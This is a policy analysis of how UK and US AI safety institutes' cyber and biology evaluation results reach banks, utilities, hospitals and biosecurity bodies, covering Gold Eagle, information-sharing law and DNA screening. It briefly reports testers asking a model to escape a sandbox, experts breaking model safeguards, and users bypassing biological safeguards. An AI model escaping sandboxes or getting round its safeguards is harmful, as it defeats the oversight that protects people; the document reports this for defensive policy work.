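The card contains one encouraging result that UK AISI's April post lacks. Testers asked Mythos Preview to break out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs. The model was good at exploiting known flaws and set-up mistakes, but found no new way out of a sandbox that was properly configured and up to date. This is perhaps the best direct support among the published results for the standard advice to patch and configure systems carefully. The result is on page 53 of a developer's document,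 where a hospital's IT manager would have had to look for it.

### How many of CAISI's tests are public

NIST announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but only a few of them seem to have public reports. By that date CAISI had published one report on the first three DeepSeek models, one on Kimi K2 Thinking and one on DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's list of CAISI news also includes a joint pre-deployment test with UK AISI from before the American institute changed its name. These four are at most a tenth of the total. NIST's list omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report, so it could be missing others.

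The true share depends on what NIST counted. The three CAISI reports contain results for about a dozen models, including the American ones used for comparison, so the share is closer to a third if NIST counted each model as a separate evaluation. But NIST mentioned "more than 40 such evaluations" directly after describing its agreements with developers, so the total may cover only tests under those agreements. In that case, most of the reports on Chinese models don't belong in the total, and almost none of the evaluations it covers has its own report.

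The two July reports and an entry on NIST's list about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, don't change the share because they came after NIST's count. Other agencies may still have seen the unpublished results through the TRAINS Taskforce.

### Does a confidential agreement make for a thinner report?

CAISI's record fits the expectation that an institute will publish fuller reports on models it can get without a confidential agreement. It published 21 pages on GLM-5.2, which it had downloaded from a public website, but since June 2025 it has apparently not published a separate report on any unreleased American model.

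But the American government had another reason to publish the Chinese results, since the AI Action Plan calls for such reports. NIST presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a response to the plan, and in the same release the commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates".

OpenAI's gpt-oss helps to separate these explanations because it is American and open-weight, so CAISI could download it as freely as any DeepSeek model. If access were the main reason for the difference, gpt-oss would probably have its own report, but it appears only as a comparison in CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking and its earlier one on DeepSeek. One model can't settle the question, and CAISI may have found gpt-oss less interesting. Still, a model's country of origin seems to explain CAISI's choices at least as well as the terms of access do.

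CAISI has also published some results that depended on special access. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for Mythos Preview, a model unavailable to the public, which CAISI tested with some safeguards switched off. Either the agreement with Anthropic allowed publication or Anthropic consented to it. But the scores are in a comparison table, and the assessment doesn't discuss what they mean for defenders. For American models, CAISI tested safeguards only on versions that ordinary customers could get, which excluded Mythos Preview. That part of the pattern fits the idea that confidential access leads to thinner reporting.

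An agreement with a developer evidently doesn't prevent a detailed public account of a model, at least of its hacking skills and once the developer has announced it. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release, then published the model's name, scores and failures. The December post on GPT-6.2 Astra gave more detail about a single attack than any of CAISI's reports on Chinese models.

Publication in Britain depends on developers continuing to provide access. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, and that neither side disclosed whether the institute would get it later. Only selected American organisations could use the model at the time, so UK AISI couldn't test it as an ordinary customer either.

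## What reaches banks, utilities and other infrastructure operators

An operator that never reads the institutes' public summaries may still hear about AI from its regulator, its trade association or a government programme. These sources could provide three different things. A capability finding describes what models can now do, such as taking over an undefended company network. A vulnerability notice identifies a flaw in a particular product and usually comes with a patch. Model access lets the operator run a powerful model on its own systems to find flaws itself.

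Most of the American programmes announced in 2026 supply notices and access, perhaps because these are easier to act on than capability findings. A community bank that gets a notice only has to install the update, but a capability finding requires more judgement, since the right response might be to pay someone to watch the bank's alarms at weekends.

Access to a model can partly replace findings about its capabilities. Engineers who spend a month running Mythos against their own bank's code will learn more about what it can do there than they could from UK AISI's public summary. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Operators with neither the model nor the staff to run it therefore probably have the greatest need for the government to tell them what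 models can do.

### What the authorities told banks

In spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street executives to discuss the cyber threat from the model. Bessent described the meeting on Fox News on 3 May. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, the two officials told the banks to take Mythos seriously and use it to find holes in their defences. Bessent called the model "a step change in the power of one large language model".

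That account includes a warning and a recommendation to use the model, but no test results. The same article describes CAISI's testing agreements without connecting them to the meeting. Bessent may have relied on CAISI's work, or given the executives figures that he didn't repeat on television. But the officials could have given the same advice after reading Anthropic's announcement, so we can't confirm that the banks received anything from an institute.

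The British ministers' open letter of 15 April is better evidence, because it presented an institute's capability finding, UK AISI's comparison of Mythos with earlier models, to company boards. But the ministers addressed it to business leaders in general, and it doesn't show what British financial regulators told banks separately, if anything.

American regulators still spoke in general terms when they testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 1 December. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed works "very closely" with the financial sector to understand how firms use AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities. She added that it spends a lot of time with banks and "our partners around the government" on the latest threats. Those partners might include CAISI, but *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026)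 doesn't mention results from either institute.

New York's Department of Financial Services has given more specific advice, recommending that the companies it regulates consider whether they need to detect and fix flaws faster. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives British companies similar advice. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes the New York department's warning that frontier models can "amplify the potency, scale, and speed" of finding flaws and ways to exploit them. The alert doesn't specify the evidence behind this warning.

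### How Gold Eagle works

Gold Eagle is the federal government's new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI. Section 2(d) of the White House's June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form it in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The Treasury had to consult the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The White House announced the launch on 14 July, nearly two weeks after the deadline.

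The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA and the Defense Department, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. It mainly coordinates fixes and doesn't direct companies to make them, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted. Officials have published little about the details, but briefings and lawyers' analyses suggest roughly this process:

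1. Companies and other participants submit flaws that they have found with AI. Officials also planned to use closed models, including Mythos, to look for more. The clearinghouse tries to prevent several teams from scanning for the same flaws.
2. Gold Eagle checks that the reported flaws are real and removes duplicates.
3. A team of engineers from industry and government decides which flaws are most urgent and works on fixes.
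4. Gold Eagle sends selected reports to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform where finders, software makers and coordinators arrange fixes and disclosure.
5. Software makers, federal agencies and infrastructure operators receive the validated information.

An official described the second and third steps in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. When the clearinghouse launched, administrators were still building a system to distribute the vulnerabilities without leaking them.

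Accounts differ on where VINCE fits. Some officials described it as the intake point for reports, but K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), another law firm's analysis, places a separate Gold Eagle platform in front of it. CISA's guidance, which is to continue using VINCE for traditional disclosures, fits the second description better. The CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, has run VINCE since 2020.

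When K&L Gates published its analysis in late July, the administration hadn't explained how it would rank vulnerabilities. CISA and the CERT Coordination Center already share a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which sorts flaws by urgency without giving them a numerical score. A flaw's urgency can vary by organization. For example, a flaw in the software that runs infusion pumps might be an emergency for a hospital but irrelevant to a bank.

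In its launch statement, the White House (2026) promises "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information" for defenders in government and the private sector. Threat information could include findings about what AI models can do, such as that they can now take over a company network if nobody is watching it. But the process deals with individual flaws and has no obvious place for such findings.

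### Results so far, and CAISI's part

The launch statement claimed that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gold Eagle's value was still unclear, and the government doesn't appear to have published results since. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, urged officials to establish a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The organisers of the British hackathons, by contrast, published the number of findings, the cost of the models and what happened to the critical flaws.

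Experts disagreed about whether the clearinghouse was needed. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, argued that the private sector was already doing the work well, and that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness about vulnerabilities. Stamos would rather rebuild CISA. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thought government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. That information would be particularly useful to a utility that can't patch a custom-built control system and needs another way to reduce the risk.

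Moussouris also warned that the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts for a programme of this size. Unless it gets more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review. The security firm Mandiant had found in March that patches already arrived an average of seven days after working attacks, so a long queue could give attackers even more time. The harm may be limited if, as Lorenc expects, few people report flaws to the clearinghouse first. If they tell the software's maker directly, it can start work on a patch while the report waits.

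A store of unpatched flaws would also be very valuable to attackers. Bracken reported that someone gained access to part of the systems of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in late November. The report doesn't connect the breach with Gold Eagle, but a bank deciding whether to give a Treasury programme a list of weaknesses might reasonably ask about it.

CAISI has no documented role in Gold Eagle. Neither Section 2 of the order nor the launch statement mentions the Commerce Department, NIST or CAISI. But if a CAISI test revealed a flaw in a product that hospitals use, CAISI could still report it through VINCE, as other researchers do. VINCE accepts some reports anonymously, and a hospital needs to know only which product to update. The resulting notice might mention neither CAISI nor the model that found the flaw, so searching public notices for CAISI's name would tell us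 very little about its contribution.

### The law that protects sharing

A bank that reports a flaw in its own systems creates evidence that it knew about the flaw. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) relays a lawyer's warning that feeding vulnerabilities into Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. But Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that bank regulators may eventually see participation, or at least considering what Gold Eagle produces, as part of sound risk management.

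The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to reduce such worries. It limits a company's liability for sharing information about cyber threats if the company meets the Act's conditions. It also exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests, protects companies from antitrust claims for cooperating, and preserves legal privilege.

K&L Gates warned that these protections don't apply automatically. Because a university operates VINCE, submitting a flaw there might not count as sharing it with the federal government. The firm advised companies to look separately at the government's Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which has its own safeguards against public disclosure and regulatory use.

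Companies also can't count on the Act remaining in force. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress then revived it through short extensions, with further lapses between them. A stopgap funding bill moved its next expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to keep the protections until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). On 8 December, three days before the deadline, the House introduced a spending bill with another short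 extension (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

A senior White House official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. The Act therefore affects how many flaws companies report, and so how many notices operators get. It probably does much less to help an institute's capability findings reach operators.

The Act's main sharing programme, Automated Indicator Sharing, sends warnings directly between participants' computers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) quotes the programme's definition of an indicator as a technical sign that "an attack is imminent or is currently underway", or that a compromise may already have happened. An institute's report that GPT-6.2 Astra beat a cyber range in all 12 runs doesn't fit this definition because it isn't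 a sign of any particular attack.

A real attack fits that definition better. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes an unskilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. The programme could send out the internet addresses behind such an attack.

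The Act seems to cover more than the programme's definition does, since both K&L Gates and Wiley Rein treat reports of software flaws as potentially protected. If so, a flaw or new attack technique that an institute discovered during a test would be more likely to qualify for protection than a score or a judgement about the trend. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI, so it is uncertain whether a model evaluation would qualify.

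Even if an evaluation did qualify, the liability protections wouldn't release CAISI from whatever it has promised the developer, which is probably its main obstacle. Another part of the Act might help more, because it requires agencies that hold cyber threat information to have procedures for sharing it outside the federal government, in classified and unclassified forms. An official who wanted to brief a power company could point to those procedures. Whether they would override a nondisclosure agreement is a separate legal question.

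The Act might be more useful to the developer than to CAISI. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI may have its own copy of a test's results and could warn a bank's security team about an attack technique. If the information qualified for protection, the company would have less reason to fear a lawsuit for sharing it.

### The planned AI information centre

American industries such as banking have information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), where companies exchange warnings about threats. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended creating one for AI. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it with CAISI and the national cyber director's office, and it would share information about AI-related cyber threats across infrastructure sectors, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

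This would have been the most direct official route from CAISI to operators. CAISI would have helped run a body set up to inform them about AI threats, and its staff could have explained what a test result meant for a company unfamiliar with cyber ranges.

It's unclear whether the administration has set the centre up. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that the clearinghouse in the June order mirrors the earlier proposal. The two have a similar aim, but the order's section on the clearinghouse doesn't include CAISI, which had a role in the proposed centre. The clearinghouse also covers a narrower subject, so a water company could receive every relevant patch notice from Gold Eagle without learning that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on an industrial site.

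### Power, water and hospitals

Section 2 of the June order separately gave CISA 30 days to release directives and guidance that would, among other things, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". After the order, CISA issued a directive about which vulnerabilities to fix first. According to Wiley Rein, such directives generally apply to federal civilian agencies and not to private companies, so a hospital can copy the approach but isn't bound by it.

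Access to an AI model may not help a small water utility much. Industrial systems can malfunction when they receive unexpected traffic, so testing them could interrupt the water supply. A careful operator would test a copy first, but many utilities have neither the staff nor the money to do that. For them, advice on what to disconnect or monitor may be more useful than a free subscription to Mythos.

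Operators in these sectors have received at least one public finding about AI capabilities, from a private company. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. The researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%.

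The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 5% for the strongest American one. This matters to utilities because attackers can download these models too. But Frenos didn't name the models, and planning an attack is easier than carrying it out while engineers are watching the plant. UK AISI's test on its industrial range is stronger evidence of what a model can do, because the institute named the model, Mythos Preview, and required it to carry out the attack.

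Sabin also mentions recent initiatives by the White House, AI companies and security organisations to lower costs and provide resources for infrastructure operators. According to Wiley Rein's alert, California announced a programme in August to help find flaws, strengthen networks and handle incidents in state systems and critical infrastructure. Sabin doesn't mention results from UK AISI or CAISI, but the institutes may still have briefed power or water companies, since a short news story could easily miss a private briefing.

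The American Hospital Association's notice *White House announces Gold Eagle initiative to improve cybersecurity for critical infrastructure* reported the launch of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that would use AI to deliver information about cyber threats and ways to fix them. The notice contained no test results, but hospitals already have a channel that could carry them.

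## What reaches biosecurity and public health bodies

The warnings that banks and utilities received were about hacking. Health agencies, defence laboratories and companies that make synthetic DNA could use the institutes' results on biology and chemistry, but the institutes have published much less for them.

### What the institutes have published

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the fullest public account and covers models released up to October 2025. UK AISI tested models on two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in 2024, and the best now score up to about 61% in biology, or 1.6 times the biologists' score.

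The institute also asked models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. An AI grader marked the protocols out of ten, and a score below five meant something essential was missing. Researchers tried some of them in a laboratory to check the marks. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024.

Models did best at working out why an experiment had failed. Experts scored 44% on biology questions of this kind, and the best models scored roughly 83%. By mid-2025, models also beat experts at giving advice based on photographs, for example of bacteria growing in a dish. This could matter a lot to a beginner, who may not know how to describe the problem in words.

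It is harder to tell how much this helps a novice in practice. UK AISI found that people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is probably real. But the institute doesn't give either group's success rate. If 10% of the internet-only group succeeded, the ratio implies that about 34% of the AI group did. If 30% succeeded, it implies about 67%. A health agency would probably find the second case more alarming.

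Writing a plan is also easier than carrying it out. UK AISI reports that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't give a success rate or a comparison group for this finding, and keener participants may have both used the model more and worked harder. The institute hopes to publish more of its laboratory results.

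Developers' safeguards against biological misuse are among their strongest. UK AISI compared these safeguards on two models. Experts broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed a new method and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the second's.

Because UK AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks, readers can't tell which procedures became easier. CAISI's July 2026 comparison of how often models block sensitive biological questions measures safeguards more than skill. In the same month, ministers promised a second Trends Report within a year. Until it appears, an agency that relies on public documents has detailed British scores mainly for models more than a year old.

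### Recipients in Britain

Most of the evidence is about agencies working with the institutes, and little of it shows anyone receiving a result. An agency may help write a biology test and never learn how a particular model scored, or get the score without knowing what the questions were.

The clearest British recipient is MI5, the domestic security service. In 2026 it launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on UK AISI and other agencies to assess emerging risks, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). EconoTimes is a minor outlet and the only source here for the institute's part in the centre. MI5's head, Ken McCallum, warned in October that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). The institute's expertise probably informs such judgements, and the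 Home Office may see them because the home secretary is responsible for MI5. But neither story identifies a test result that MI5 received.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does biological defence research at Porton Down, so it would be an obvious partner for biology tests. UK AISI's factsheet doesn't name Dstl, and its passage on defence science agencies mentions no threats except cyber ones.

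The UK government's July 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, details the work of the UK Health Security Agency and many other bodies. It mentions the institute only as the publisher of the Trends Reports. The government expects the second Trends Report, which became available to officials and the public on the same day, to inform policy on AI and biology.

Britain already has systems it could use to share confidential findings. Fourteen departments and agencies use the Biothreats Radar, which combines outbreak reports, government data and open-source intelligence, and officials plan to add classified data sharing. The government also wants departments to "share data by default". However, it built these systems for data about diseases, and a warning about an AI model would be unusual. The progress report notes that some work under the strategy is secret, so the lack of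 any mention of test results is weak evidence that nobody shared them.

In October the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, including model credits and trusted model access. The lab is part of an initiative that also includes the Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and Dstl. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) mentions UK AISI only as an example of how to organise such a body.

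Health agencies may therefore learn about frontier models much as the large banks did, by using them. This is a worse substitute for safety institute findings in biology than in banking. A bank that uses Mythos to attack its own systems sees roughly what an attacker would see. The lab will start with detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, and an expert who designs a vaccine with a model learns little about how much it would help a malicious beginner.

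Information may also travel through personal contacts. UK AISI's staff include weapons inspectors and public health researchers, and some came from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They presumably still know people in their old fields. But The Star doesn't indicate whether any are on loan from a health agency, and no public document cited here shows the Health Security Agency receiving results from the institute or helping with its tests.

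### Recipients in the United States

The ways American biologists can take part in the tests are better documented. The national laboratories in the TRAINS Taskforce include Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Oak Ridge, according to the Department of Energy. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that the administration's plan also calls for CAISI to lead evaluations with agencies that have expertise in biological risks. A Livermore scientist who helps run a biology test could learn the result directly.

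The health department's position is much less clear. NIH was among the taskforce's founders, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which would investigate an outbreak, was not. It may have joined since. These sources contain no public record of CAISI giving it a biology result.

Research institutions could use such results too. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on dangerous life sciences research that also calls for monitoring the risks from AI. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that "the entirety of the biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A university could assess and monitor those risks more easily if it knew which kinds of work AI models had made easier.

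Congress seems to be working largely without institute findings, at least in public. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, covers DNA screening, pending bills and the companies' own safety frameworks. It doesn't mention CAISI or any of its tests. Its evidence of misuse is Anthropic's September report that some users had bypassed the company's biological safeguards. Those users were working scientists, and Anthropic didn't claim that they meant harm. Members of Congress may have heard more in hearings or classified briefings.

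The most explicit account of test results reaching biosecurity officials comes from outside government. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models' biological skills, gave a national security briefing on frontier models in 2025 to bring evaluation results to senior decision-makers. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* adds that it briefed CAISI staff working on biology-related standards, so in that case the institute was receiving the information.

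### Why a general warning is not enough

The NCSC can usefully tell every company to patch faster without explaining how a model broke into a test network, because the same few measures stop many different attacks. Health agencies have fewer measures that work so broadly, and theirs take longer to arrange, so they need to know which step of an attack has become easier before they choose a measure.

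That detail may be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. If an institute announced that models had become very good at coaching beginners through a particular step, an attacker would learn where to rely on a model and where to look for a human expert.

The danger also lasts longer than in computing. Once most users have installed a patch, the description of the flaw is fairly harmless. There is no comparable fix for a new virus, and even the international goal for producing a vaccine is 100 days. A published detail about making a pathogen could remain dangerous for years.

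Information about the defences can be hazardous too. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want 90% of DNA suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. They also want "strategic ambiguity", meaning policies and disclosures that don't let criminals work out which suppliers might let an order through. Publishing each supplier's test score would help honest customers choose, but it would also show criminals which suppliers are more likely to miss a dangerous order.

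In biology, an institute could warn most of the people who need the details of a finding without publishing them, because far fewer organisations make DNA to order or handle dangerous pathogens than the hundreds of thousands that run computer networks.

### DNA screening as a place to use the findings

A test result could improve the screening of DNA orders even if it never reaches the DNA companies. The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026, which will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with a screening system that NIST has verified. The screeners will report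 flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.

NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and will test suppliers and screeners by trying to get past their checks. If CAISI found that a model could help disguise a dangerous sequence, it could tell the NIST colleagues who run those tests, and they could add similar disguised sequences. Suppliers and screeners would then have to catch them, but wouldn't need to know which model had prompted the change or how it had helped with the disguise.

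NIST thinks AI could design dangerous sequences that current tools can't detect, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing, and NIST's programme on synthetic DNA is studying the risks from AI design tools. But neither that briefing nor NTI's article describes a role for CAISI in screening. CAISI's public work also focuses mainly on general-purpose models, while the greatest risk of disguised sequences may come from specialised biological tools. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI lead tests of those tools with the taskforce's support, and warns that proposed budget cuts threaten both CAISI and NIST.

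The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories and companies, and NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on funding. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends using federal purchasing rules and building on NIST's benchmarks to extend screening. British screening guidance is voluntary, and the government is still deciding whether to make it law.

AI companies might well accept this use of their test results. In June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter with leaders of American DNA manufacturers asking Congress for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The developers clearly see the suppliers as part of the defence, though supporting a law doesn't mean they would agree to disclose a confidential finding.

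### A hypothetical finding

Suppose an institute finds that people with no laboratory training complete one difficult step much more often with guidance from a new model. The step comes after the ordered DNA has arrived, so stricter screening of the sequence wouldn't directly address their higher success rate.

The institute could tell a screening company that a customer's inexperience is now weaker evidence that an order is harmless. It could also state its confidence, the broad class of orders the warning covers, and when comparable open-weight models are likely to appear. The company could then check new customers who place such orders more carefully, without needing the name of the step, the prompts or the transcripts. A warning that is too broad would delay small legitimate laboratories.

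A public health laboratory would need to know more about the biology, including which broad group of pathogens was involved and whether its routine tests would detect them. The institute should give this information only to named staff who have secure systems, and could still withhold the successful advice.

The laboratory could also use a vaguer warning. Metagenomic testing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so staff don't have to guess the pathogen in advance. Eighteen NHS sites are setting up such services for severe respiratory illness, with an average time to diagnosis of seven hours, according to the UK government. A warning that more people may soon be able to work with pathogens is enough reason to expand this kind of testing, though it is too vague for deciding which vaccine to stockpile.

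The institute could tell the public that models now give beginners more help with laboratory work, and report an average result across several tasks without revealing which step had changed. It should also explain that completing one step is a long way from making a weapon. UK AISI did something similar in the Trends Report, but publishing both groups' success rates would have made the result easier to interpret without revealing the procedure.

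### Secrecy and vetted recipients

The case for secrecy is stronger for biological findings than for hacking findings. An attacker can easily test a model's hacking advice by running it on a computer. Testing biological advice takes equipment, materials and time, and a beginner may not know whether a failure came from bad advice or their own mistake. An official result that identifies the model and the step it can help with would remove much of that uncertainty. Nobody could take the result back after a leak, and the harm might be enormous.

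But these are stronger arguments against publication than against telling a few qualified people. The national laboratories and Dstl already do secret work and handle dangerous material. Sharing a short finding with their biologists would add little risk, especially if some of them helped write the test.

Sharing findings with companies is harder. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium already has a common protocol for checking orders and customers, and the American policy will soon add government-certified suppliers. The industry also has a Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) lists among its key terms. Any of these could help an institute find the right people. But a certificate for screening DNA doesn't show that a company can keep a secret, so most suppliers should probably get an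 instruction or an updated screening test instead of the finding behind it.

The proposed scheme for sharing information between AI institutes would sort findings by benefit and risk, and NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Neither proposal specifies which biological results UK AISI or CAISI should give to DNA suppliers or health laboratories.

In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security gave the White House a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it released findings from the report about two months later, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). An institute could also give officials a biology result before publishing it, using the interval to brief health agencies and update the screening tests.

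## How much notice defenders have had

A hospital or power company can do more with a warning that comes early, and two intervals determine how early it is. The first is the time between an institute learning what a model can do and a defender getting a warning it can use. The second is the time between that warning and the release of an open-weight model with the same ability. An institute can't do much about when that model is released, so each day it cuts from the first interval adds a day to the second.

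### When the institutes knew

The institutes often don't publish the dates of their tests, which usually hides the first interval. A few dates are public, mostly as minor details in posts about something else:

| Finding | When the institute knew | Public warning | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight models trail by 6 to 10 months in cyber | During 2025 | July 2026 | Over 6 months |
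| Length of cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months, not eight | February 2026 | Ministers' letter, 15 April 2026 | About 7 to 10 weeks |
| Mythos Preview can take over a simulated company network | Not published | April 2026 | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 can sometimes do the same | 16 to 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | At most 7 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra can beat the Zero Energy range | About 10 to 13 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | About 18 to 21 days |

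These intervals end at a public warning, so an agency that got a private briefing would have waited less. The Kimi K3 figure assumes the institutes had no access to the model before its launch.

The 2025 comparison of open and closed models took the longest to come out, which seems odd because knowing the gap in months would hardly help an attacker. UK AISI described the tests as internal and didn't explain why it had held the results back. It may have thought they weren't worth a separate post.

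The missing date for Mythos Preview matters more because UK AISI tested the model before Anthropic announced it on 7 April, so British officials may have had a head start of days or weeks. In the US, the June order lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, which could give officials a similar head start. In both countries, outsiders would need the testing dates to know how much of that time defenders got.

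### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026 UK AISI published its first public estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed models in cyber capabilities. The researchers tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, matched them to closed models that had performed about as well, and counted the months between the release dates. They concluded that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind. An earlier figure of 6 to 10 months came from models released between January and September 2025.

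Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. Eighteen suited people with some technical background but little security experience, while only eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

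The upper end of the estimate comes from The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't one of the best closed models at hacking. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this range, so "4 to 7 months" fits the best open-weight model better than it fits both models.

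UK AISI put less weight on the range results because it has only a few ranges and couldn't tell whether a model stopped making progress because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, both open models, so an attacker using them could make up for some of the difference in skill by trying more often.

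The biggest limitation is that the matching closed models all predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were much better at hacking than their predecessors. UK AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. A security manager who counted 4 to 7 months from 7 April would have expected an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November.

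Evidence from the autumn suggests this would have been too pessimistic, at least for the first part of that period. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a new estimate that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones, based on GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability. If Epoch counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

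Epoch's estimate may be longer for reasons other than a slowdown among open-weight developers. Epoch used different tests from UK AISI, and after closed models jump ahead, the lag grows by a month every month until an open model catches up. In May, Epoch had estimated an average lag of four months across all subjects, so open models may be further behind than average in hacking.

Defenders get no notice of some attacks. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users hadn't yet received them. Hospitals can't install an update they haven't received, so Firefox's developers would have to shorten the delay.

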